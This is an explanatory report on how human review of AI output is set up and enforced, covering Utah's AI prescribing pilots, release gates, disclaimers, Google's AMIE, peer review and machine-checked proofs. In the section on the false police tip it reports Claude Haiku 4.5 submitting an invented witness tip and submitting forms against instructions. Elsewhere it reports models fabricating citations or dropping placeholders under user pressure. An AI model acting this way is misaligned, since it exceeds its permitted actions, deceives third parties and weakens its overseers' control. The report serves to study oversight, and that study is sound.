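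Out of every 100 requests, physicians accepted about 66 renewals and questioned six. They agreed with about 19 escalations and considered nine unnecessary. Overall, they agreed with about 85% of the decisions. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

At least one of two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases, but that figure overstates the software's performance. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Second physicians overruled about two thirds of the first physicians' doubts, and they would presumably have questioned some of the renewals that the first had accepted.

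Physicians disagree with one another, so the 91% figure means little unless we know how often two physicians would agree on the same cases. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies' public reports to compare the rate of disagreement between AI and physicians with a measured rate between humans. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the Medical Licensing Board, officials said that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other.

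This is encouraging, but equal agreement doesn't mean equal safety. Two doctors who differ over whether to wait for a cholesterol test do much less harm than software that overlooks signs of internal bleeding. The state's first progress report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published risk scale and found none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician had approved every renewal, so this is the safety record of the software and a physician together.

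Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. Patients would get their medicine more easily, but the newly approved cases would be ones the software used to escalate, so its existing approval record would not include them. In commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warned of a similar problem, in which a vendor changes a product substantially after adoption and nobody examines it as closely as the first time. A company that retunes its software should have to start the 250 cases again, at least for the kinds of cases the change affects. The state said it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

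Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

### Agreement and correctness

Doctronic's physicians review decisions the software has already made, and reviewers in that position often miss errors. Each error they accept counts as an agreement, so concordance can overstate an AI system's accuracy.

The size of the effect follows from the quantities used earlier, where e is the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of correct answers that reviewers overrule:

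concordance = (1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × (1 − d)

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overrule 1% of its correct answers. If they notice a third of its errors, as the 20 doctors editing patient messages did, concordance is about 96%. If they notice 90%, concordance is about 90%. With a pass mark of 95%, the same AI would pass only with the careless reviewers. A company whose own physicians do the reviewing has no commercial reason to choose careful ones.

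Concordance can also make a system look worse than it is. If an AI and a physician each make the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they agree in only 90.5% of cases. Doctronic's 91% could therefore come from software that is as good as a physician or a good deal worse.

If physicians decided before seeing the AI's answer, it wouldn't sway them, but this wouldn't help when they and the software lack the same fact. Doctronic's reviewers judged the renewals on the information the software had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the physician and the software could independently reach the same wrong answer. To find such errors, someone has to obtain the full health record for some of the cases or track what happens to the patients.

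### Nolla Health and the October 2026 agreements

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, starting with about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review in the first phase. Nolla Health goes further, with software that diagnoses mild to moderate acne and writes first-time prescriptions.

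A Nolla patient uploads photographs of their face and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne and picks a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. It must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the three stages of review. Prescriptions for the first 100 patients get prior review. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions out and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the middle stage at about 500 patients.)

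The state requires two reviewing physicians in the first stage, and both must approve the prescription independently. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreements, also says two, while HealthDay mentions one. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops.

Nolla's terms improve on Doctronic's by setting a minimum agreement rate that the company must reach. Two independent physicians review every case, which can provide the human baseline that Doctronic's 97% lacked. Nolla also met the Medical Licensing Board before it got approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Legion Health's terms require even higher agreement, more than 98% over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would have failed both companies' tests.

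A pass mark is only as informative as the number of cases behind it, and 100 patients are few. If the physicians find no errors at all, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The 95% mark allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions. Software with which physicians would disagree 9% of the time in the long run has about a one in ten chance of passing by luck. The rule on hard stops sounds absolute, but it depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If there were only five among the first 100 and the software caught them all, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. (The state's own account says the record must cover "hundreds of cases", which would help, though it is hard to square with a first stage of 100 patients.)

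Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Testing that many cases could measure the error rate far more precisely than testing 100 patients, provided the cases resemble those of the app's users, some of whom will take bad photographs or fail to mention a pregnancy.

For most of Nolla's patients the stakes are low. Luis Wenus, the chief executive, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are already sold without a prescription. A 3% error rate is tolerable when the usual result is skin irritation, though John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own at all and doubts that it can meet the standard required of humans. The same amount of evidence would be far too little for blood thinners, so a state using Nolla's terms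 as a model should lengthen the first stage for more dangerous drugs.

### What a 10% sample catches

Suppose that five of Nolla's prescriptions in some month are seriously wrong. Each has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one is included is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

In most months like this, the physician would see none of the five. They may also miss a bad case that is in the sample. If they recognise 60% of the bad cases they review, the chance of finding at least one falls to 27%. A 5% sample, the least that Doctronic's agreement allows, would have a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. The physician would have to review 37% of prescriptions to have a 90% chance of including at least one.

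Sampling is better at detecting frequent errors. If 20 prescriptions were wrong instead of five, a 10% sample would include at least one of them 88% of the time. Sampling can therefore show fairly quickly that an update has broken something, but it is a poor way to find rare, disastrous errors.

The number of cases in a sample matters much more than the percentage. For a company that writes 50 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is five prescriptions, too few to learn much from. For a company that writes 100,000, it is 10,000, probably more than needed to estimate the error rate. A rule that set a minimum number of cases would work better for both.

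Reviewers can also focus on high-risk cases. If 50 of 1,000 renewals in a month are for blood thinners, a random 10% sample will include about five of them. With the same 100 reviews, a physician could instead check all 50 and a random 50 of the others, though the estimate for the low-risk drugs would be rougher.

In addition to sample reviews, the state requires companies running pilots like Nolla's to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, suspend automatic prescribing and go back to physician review of every case. This is a strong safeguard against harm that somebody recognises. A patient whose face burns after using a new cream will probably blame the cream, but an emergency doctor treating a patient who bleeds three weeks after a routine refill has less reason to suspect the software that approved it.

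## How review is enforced in software and provider contracts

Even if a hospital requires a pharmacist to review every dose an AI model suggests, a busy nurse can copy an unreviewed dose off the screen. The hospital's software can prevent this by withholding each dose until the pharmacist has reviewed it. The company that supplies the model can also penalize the hospital for skipping the review, but it rarely knows whether the review happened, so enforcement depends mostly on the software.

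### One dose through a release gate

Suppose the painkiller draft says, "This patient should take 350 mg a day, which is safe with his other medicines." The assistant has applied the hospital's weight-based dosing rule to last year's weight of 70 kg. The patient now weighs 58 kg, so the dose should be 290 mg. A release gate would process the draft like this:

```
held = []
for claim in split_into_claims(draft):
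    claim.type     = classify(claim)
    claim.evidence = attach_evidence(claim)
    if needs_review(claim) or claim.evidence is missing:
        hold(claim)
        held.add(claim)

for claim in held:
    reviewer = find_reviewer(claim.field, claim.licence)
    decision = reviewer.examine(claim)    # approve, change or reject
    record(claim, reviewer, decision, time)

if every claim in held is approved:
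    release(draft)
else:
    return_for_revision(draft)            # changed claims start again
```

The sentence contains two claims, one about the dose and one about interactions, and both trigger review because they are advice for a particular patient. Every step can go wrong, but if all goes well, the pharmacist notices the date on the weight, changes the dose to 290 mg and approves the claim about interactions. The new dose then goes through the gate with its own evidence.

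| Step | What should happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The software separates the dose from the claim about interactions | It treats the sentence as one claim, and the pharmacist checks only the arithmetic |
| Classify | It labels both claims as advice | "Patients like this usually take 350 mg" passes as general information |
| Attach evidence | It shows the weight, kidney test and medicines, with dates | It shows last year's weight with no date |
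| Hold | Nobody outside the pharmacy can see the dose | The assistant can also send email or write to the ward's ordering system |
| Route | A pharmacist with a current licence receives the claims | Nobody suitable is on duty, so a manager gives everyone approval rights |
| Record | The log keeps the wording, evidence, name, decision and time | The log shows a click, which doesn't prove that anyone read the claim |
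| Release or return | The ward receives exactly what the pharmacist approved | Someone edits the text after approval |

The gate also misses warnings that the assistant leaves out, because it can only hold claims that appear in the draft. Better software at any one step won't fix this, so the pharmacist needs to see the whole draft and the patient's record, not just a queue of sentences.

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) propose that the record of each claim include its exact wording, the type of claim, the evidence and where to find it, the approval status, the approver's role, the time and every later revision. They designed this record for scientific papers. A hospital would also need the approver's name and licence number.

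### Five means of enforcement

Software teams have five common ways to make a system respect a review requirement. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. a disclaimer on the answer;
2. a written instruction to the model;
3. a classifier, meaning a second program that reads each output and blocks or rewrites what looks like advice;
4. permissions that leave the system no way to publish;
5. a logged sign-off, without which nothing can leave.

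A disclaimer doesn't block unreviewed claims, and an instruction works only if the model follows it. A classifier works even when the model ignores instructions, but it can misjudge a sentence. Permissions work however the sentence is worded, though on their own they only keep the dose in the pharmacy and don't get anyone to check it. A required sign-off gets a pharmacist to check the dose, provided that permissions prevent the assistant from sending it to the ward without approval. Without that restriction, the sign-off log doesn't enforce review.

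### Disclaimers have nearly disappeared

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 health questions taken from common internet searches, asking each model every question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said explicitly that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count a suggestion to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

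The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The 2025 figure is an average of four models from four companies, none of which exceeded 2.1%. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest, at 2.5%, on questions about medication safety and drug interactions, which would include a question about the painkiller.

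The researchers also showed the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual models don't support the 2025 number. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of those about the other images. With Gemini included, the average for the four 2025 models is about 10%.

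The newest models in this count are from early 2025. The researchers also used the companies' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any warning a company shows beside its chat window.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. The adaptation is the useful part, because readers will probably stop noticing a warning that is the same on every answer. The patient still has to check the answer, however well the disclaimer is worded.

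### How far written instructions work

To measure what instructions alone can achieve, Jha and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, four real papers at a time and asked for a literature review on six subtopics. Two of the subtopics appeared in none of the papers, but the request required a citation for every subtopic.

Without further rules, 34 of GPT-5.2's 135 citations were either made up or gave a real paper the wrong author or year. GPT-4o mini made up none, but it covered the missing subtopics in confident prose with no citation. Neither model said that evidence was missing. The researchers then told the models to cite only the papers supplied and to mark any gap with a placeholder. With these instructions, the models made up none of 168 citations and marked 88 of 90 gaps.

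Those few lines of text had a large effect, but the instructions worked less well in the group's other, preliminary tests. When the researchers asked for a more compelling version of a cautious paragraph, the models overstated its claims in all 45 revisions without the instructions and in 28 of 45 with them. In another test, the user replied that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then replaced the placeholder in 26 of 36 gaps, and GPT-5.2 did so in two of 24.

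The stronger model resisted pressure better, and today's models may well improve on it. But in a hospital, the pressure will often come from a tired doctor with a good reason to want an answer, and the assistant has probably also been instructed to be helpful.

### The false police tip

An instruction also can't forbid what its writer didn't think of. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its models' actions on real websites, including one case that involved a false statement to the police.

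On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and submitted the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

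Claude's instructions ruled out buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they didn't mention forms. After reading the transcript, Anthropic thought the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but the police still had a false statement from a supposed witness in a murder case.

No person checked the tip before it went out. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The only check that worked was therefore the recipient's, and it may have worked by luck, since officials didn't explain why the tip went to spam.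 The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A clearer instruction might have prevented this tip, but not reliably. In a separate evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway because it predicted that there would be one more confirmation page.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* lists the other changes. The company dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and added tools that detect and block unsafe actions on the web. Anthropic is also fixing training exercises that rewarded models for working around restrictions, and extending its alignment training to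 web search and computer use. In tests, the new tools blocked every case in the report, which is a good sign but little evidence of how they would handle cases nobody has found yet.

Of these changes, removing internet access is the one a hospital should copy, because a model with no connection can't submit a form, even if its instructions don't forbid it. An automated research assistant needs to read the web, so the hospital can instead give it an account that can fetch pages and write to a drafts folder but has no access to email, web forms or the ward's ordering system.

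Anthropic sets requirements for customers whose equipment acts on a model's output without human approval. For a drug pump, any limit on the dose must come from the pump or from a controller that works independently of the model. For a dose in a written report, the company requires only that a qualified person review it, and lets the customer decide how to ensure this.

### AMIE with a physician's approval

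Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that talks with patients to work out what might be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE that combines a classifier with physician sign-off. It takes the patient's history but does not give a diagnosis or tailored recommendation, including a suggested test, until a physician approves it.

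The system first asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family. It then lists possible diagnoses, which it keeps from the patient, and asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it reads back a summary for the patient to correct and explains that a physician will look at the conversation. A second AI program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, up to three times.

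The system then writes a note in the format doctors commonly use, covering what the patient said, any measurements, the likely diagnosis and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the full conversation, note and message on one screen, can edit the note and message, and must either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient doesn't wait in the chat, so the physician can do this later.

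Google tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician with only a few years' experience, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them were allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and another group rated the results.

The classifier worked fairly well. Raters found no individual advice in 90% of g-AMIE's conversations, compared with 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72% for the physicians. The raters did not consider any of g-AMIE's lapses to be definite advice. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. But only one rater judged each conversation, and people disagree about what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE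 conversations, they agreed on 80%, and this disagreement limits how accurate a classifier can be.

The physicians' edits, however, reduced the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 13 of the 60 cases and improved it in only about four. The first diagnosis on g-AMIE's list was correct in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the less experienced physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93% of cases, but raters thought they had edited it inappropriately, or failed to edit it when they should have, in 43% of cases.

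Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons this may understate what the reviewers contributed. The physicians had no training in the task and couldn't ask the patient a quick question. They consistently removed details the AI had made up, which the ratings may not have captured well. They and the raters may also have had different ideas of what a good note is. These points are reasonable, but the study offers no evidence that review improved the diagnoses. Review did make a physician answerable for each decision, and it took about 60% of the time an earlier study had measured for a full text consultation.

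A hospital that copies the design should keep both the AI's original and the physician's version, because it can't tell from a log of approvals alone whether its physicians' edits help.

Other companies review conversations as they happen. The telehealth company Alan assigns every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. If bad advice has already gone out, this catches it sooner than an end-of-day review would, but the service can only handle as many patients as its doctors have time for.

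AMIE has since been tested at an academic primary care practice, where it took histories from patients with urgent concerns and offered possible diagnoses (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). People supervised in real time and never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is encouraging for AMIE, but the study tested live supervision, not approval afterwards. A nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

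### Paper Pilot and AI reviewers

The design of Paper Pilot, a set of rules for writing scientific papers with a chatbot, forbids research groups from letting a second AI system approve what the first one writes, which may be tempting because human reviewers are slow. AI reviewers may point out gaps, check consistency and recommend changes. Only the "manuscript owner", a human, may decide whether the science is valid, whether the method is adequate, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether to release the paper.

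The owner must approve the work at eight gates: scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, the AI reviewers' recommendations, each section and the final release. Each gate has conditions that block progress, such as a number with no source. If an AI reviewer approves an unsupported claim or misrepresents a source, the owner must overrule it.

Paper Pilot also requires the assistant to label every claim as a grounded fact, inference, assumption or placeholder. In the painkiller draft, the pooled estimate of a 19% increase in bleeding risk depends on the assumption that both trials measured the same underlying effect. The assistant would have to label that assumption, and the paper couldn't go out until the owner had explicitly accepted it. If a later edit presented the assumption as a fact, the claim would go back for approval.

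The weak point is the owner, who is normally an author of the paper. Nobody independent has to look at it, and the owner needs no particular qualification. A pharmacist who doesn't know what a random-effects method is could accept the assumption without understanding it. Jha and colleagues say the design could be extended to several approvers, including a statistician, which would fix much of this. They also acknowledge that the gates are only instructions to a chatbot, with no software to block a claim that fails. Their tests show how the chatbot can stop following those instructions under pressure.

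Eight human decisions per paper may also be more than people can manage. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. At eight decisions per paper, people would have to make over 1,300 decisions in about 17 days, and more if the owner approved every section separately.

Pal and Mueller built software that helps experts choose which of these papers to read, using measures such as novelty and scores from an automated reviewer. They say it doesn't replace expert review. The scores alone would be a poor guide, since about three quarters of the 103 papers they analysed scored between 5 and 6. Sorting is harmless as long as the unread papers stay unpublished, but if the laboratory releases them, it has in effect replaced expert review with automated review.

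### What a provider can do to a customer

Contracts add a penalty imposed from outside the hospital. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation and have the authority to change it, and that person remains responsible for its accuracy. A clerk who approves doses without reading them, or a pharmacist who isn't allowed to change them, wouldn't satisfy the policy.

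Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how customers use its models. If the company suspects a violation, even without proof, it may warn the customer, limit access (for example, by capping the number of requests), or suspend or close the account. A customer who opens another account to get around a ban breaks the policy again. Some of Anthropic's products also block certain outputs as the model produces them, but a block doesn't necessarily mean the customer has done anything wrong.

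Suspension would be a serious punishment for a hospital that has built its systems around one model, but whether it deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose skipping review would save a hospital $200,000 a year in pharmacists' time, and a suspension would cost it $2 million. Skipping review then saves money on average if the yearly chance of suspension is below 10%. The real chance is probably far lower than that, because the provider can't see the review.

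### Why the provider can't see the review

Suppose the hospital's software sends the patient's record to the model, and the model returns "350 mg". The provider's systems handle both messages. The pharmacist then corrects the dose to 290 mg in the hospital's own software, which the provider can't access. The provider would see the same traffic if the hospital had sent the 350 mg dose to the ward without review.

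A provider's monitoring can detect that a customer is generating doses for individuals, and sometimes that a product presents itself as a doctor. To learn whether a professional was involved, the provider has to ask the customer or wait for a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit.

The developer who asked about the longevity app on OpenAI's forum says in *API usage policy* that OpenAI's legal department had no objection to the app after receiving a link to it. But the department said that a disclaimer wasn't enough, and that the app had to give only general information, make no health recommendations and store no personal data. The developer changed some of the marketing. If this is accurate, OpenAI gave useful advice about the app's design, but nothing in the developer's account suggests that the company later checked what the app told its users.

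Providers could check more by requiring customers that give medical advice to name their reviewers, verifying the reviewers' licences, and inspecting a sample of sign-off logs each year. Anthropic already vets some customers in other fields, through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, before it relaxes certain safeguards for them. Its policy mentions no such programme for medical advice. Inspecting logs would be expensive, and the logs contain patients' records. A provider that had read them might also find it harder to argue that a bad dose was entirely the customer's fault.

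Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's clause on licensed professionals was meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said that such terms make malpractice claims harder because those claims require some kind of agreement to give advice. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms, though he doubted that anyone knows whether the terms will hold up in court. All three were discussing legal advice, but the same clause covered medical advice.

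They are probably right about the motive, but the clause still has some use. The hospital knows the patient, employs the pharmacist and controls the ordering system, so the duty belongs there. Its pharmacists can also cite the clause when a manager wants to drop the check. The clause does much less to restrain a two-person company that sells a health app, employs no clinician and would lose little more than its account if it broke the clause.

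## Scientific claims and the gates of publication

The AI companies' policies let the hospital release the pooled estimate in the painkiller draft, a 19% higher risk of stomach bleeding, without expert review. If the pharmacist wants the figure to enter the scientific record, other people can stop it. Authors have to put their names to it, a preprint server has to post it or a journal accept it, and evidence reviewers, such as Cochrane's, have to decide whether to rely on it. Most of the rules leave the checking to the authors.

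### What the rules require of people

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). To count as an author, a person must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Since 2023 the ICMJE has told journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because they can't be held accountable for the work. Authors who use AI must disclose how they used it, and must check and edit what it produces. Referees must ask the journal's permission before they use AI, partly because uploading an unpublished manuscript can breach confidentiality.

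None of this requires an author to be competent in statistics, so the journal relies on its referees to notice that the analysis assumes a single underlying effect.

Preprint servers post papers before any referee has seen them. The best known is arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, so the bleeding estimate would probably go to a medical preprint server. arXiv's moderators check that a paper belongs there and looks like research, but don't referee it. Like the ICMJE, arXiv holds authors responsible for the contents and requires them to disclose significant use of AI.

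arXiv has also recently begun limiting submissions. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review and position papers in 2025 unless they had already passed peer review, citing a surge that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. One AI system described earlier wrote 166 papers in about 17 days, which a single submitter would now need almost seven years to post.

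Cochrane's methods standards require at least two people, working independently, to decide which studies qualify for a review and to extract the outcome data. A 2025 position statement from Cochrane and three other evidence-review organisations lets authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They must keep human oversight, report any use in which the AI makes or suggests a judgement, and remain responsible for the result.

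In the painkiller example, two people would each copy the results and standard errors from the trials and then compare their figures. If the assistant had copied a standard error wrongly, they would very likely notice, whereas a referee who read only the finished paper probably wouldn't. The drawback, as when reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer, is that people repeat much of the assistant's work.

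### Invented references and AI-written reviews

Some authors are failing to check even their references, although anyone can detect a made-up one by looking for the paper it names. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. Other counts are lower. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned more than 4,800 of the NeurIPS papers and reported invented citations in about 50, or 1%.

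An invented reference in a published paper means that no author opened the source and no referee noticed, though the experiment may still be sound. Software could look up every reference before a paper reaches referees, leaving them more time for harder questions, such as whether two trials measured the same thing.

Some referees are also delegating their reviews to AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, were written entirely by AI. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, and is only as reliable as that software. Naito notes that widely used detectors once misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Detectors also analyze only the wording, so they can't show whether a referee studied the paper and then had a chatbot write up the notes.

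If the estimate is roughly right, most papers were affected. Suppose that each paper gets four reviews and that the AI-written ones are scattered at random. The chance that a paper has at least one is

1 − 0.79⁴ = 61%

The editors of such a conference think they have four expert opinions, but one of the four is often unlabelled chatbot output.

Naito blames volume for much of this. If V is the number of papers, L the time needed to review one properly and C the reviewers' available time, proper review is possible only when

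V × L ≤ C

When V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring more reviewers delays overload only briefly. At 30% growth, doubling a conference's reviewers would delay it by 2.6 years. Naito argues for limits like arXiv's because slowing the growth helps for longer. The argument is theoretical, and a limit per person doesn't stop more people from submitting.

Reviewer numbers can also grow faster than Naito assumes. Submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubled from about 15,000 for 2025 to more than 30,000 for 2026, and the organisers nearly tripled the committee, to over 28,000 people. But they had to recruit from a wider pool, and some of the new referees may have had little experience.

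### The AAAI trial

The same conference tried using AI openly. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human referee.

The software examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five separate stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The organisers inspected an early batch by hand, and people also looked at the results of an automated quality check at the end. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

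Authors and committee members could rate the AI and human reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). The human reviews did better at not overemphasising minor issues (0.38), avoiding technical errors of their own (0.22) and, by a small margin, avoiding unhelpful suggestions.

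The survey collected opinions about reviews from people who chose to respond. Only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, so at least 91% of the AI reviews got no rating. Authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but authors also had more reason to resent human referees, because a human review could get their paper rejected while the AI review carried no score.

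Of the committee members who rated an AI review, 47% agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. For the rest, the review may have confirmed what they already thought, or they may have skimmed it; many respondents found the AI reviews too long.

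Biswas and colleagues also planted flaws in published papers and found that their system caught many more of them than a simple AI-generated review did. That comparison doesn't show how human referees would have done. On this evidence, an extra AI review is well worth a dollar, but nobody has measured the risk a conference would take by replacing a human referee with one.

### Sixty claims about brain scans

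Peer review usually judges a whole paper. In *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, Can, Tran and colleagues (2026) had experts judge single claims, which is closer to what a release gate requires. Their software generated 2,783 claims from measurements of 10,370 brain scans, for example that the thickness of a named brain region is associated with scores on a memory and thinking test. It filled in sentence templates from statistical results, so the claims lack the fluent padding of a language model's prose and probably some of its errors.

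A neuroscientist, a geriatrician and a radiologist each assessed the same 60 claims. They accepted 15, asked for minor revisions to 17 and major revisions to 19, rejected five, and disagreed on the other four. Only a quarter of the claims were therefore fit to release unchanged, although the software had calculated every one from real data. The experts complained of obscure terms, too little caution and summaries that covered too much of the brain. Some rejected claims reversed the direction of an association.

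On average, the claims scored about 4.05 out of 5 for both plausibility and faithfulness to the evidence, and 4.2 for clarity. A laboratory that released claims based on these high averages would have let through many that needed major revision.

Agreement between the experts was moderate. Can and colleagues report it as an intraclass correlation, which runs from about 0, when scores reflect only the reviewers' differences and noise, to 1, when they reflect only differences between the claims. It was 0.69 for plausibility, 0.67 for clarity and 0.63 for faithfulness, and lower for usefulness and confidence. These figures describe the average of three reviewers. A standard formula gives the reliability of one reviewer working alone:

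r₁ = r₃ ÷ (3 − 2 × r₃)

The figure is 0.43 for plausibility and 0.36 for faithfulness. Most review requirements specify one signature before release, so the decision would depend heavily on which reviewer was on duty.

ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed the same claims. ChatGPT came closest to the experts on plausibility, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This can't be compared with the similar figure for the experts' agreement with one another, which is a different statistic. A rank correlation measures whether ChatGPT put the claims in a similar order, so a reviewer that scored every claim a point too high could still get a perfect 1. Both models tended to score clarity higher than the experts did. They could reasonably choose which claims an expert should see first, but these results don't support letting them approve any.

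Some weaknesses were invisible to every reviewer, human or AI. When Can and colleagues measured the same scans with two different programs, the programs largely agreed on which brain regions had stronger or weaker associations (rank correlation 0.90). But they differed on which regions provided the main support for a claim. Typically, only about 10% of all the regions identified by either program were identified by both, and this share varied with the statistical adjustments. An expert can judge whether a claim such as "this region shrinks in Alzheimer's disease" is plausible, but somebody has to rerun the analysis to learn whether it would hold with different software.

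### When a machine can do the checking

Mathematics is the one field where software can take over much of the expert's reading. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains why people find these machine-checked proofs hard to write. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, while Lean needs every step and has only a small part of mathematics available so far.

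On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anybody could read, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, so that a bug in one was unlikely to let an error through.

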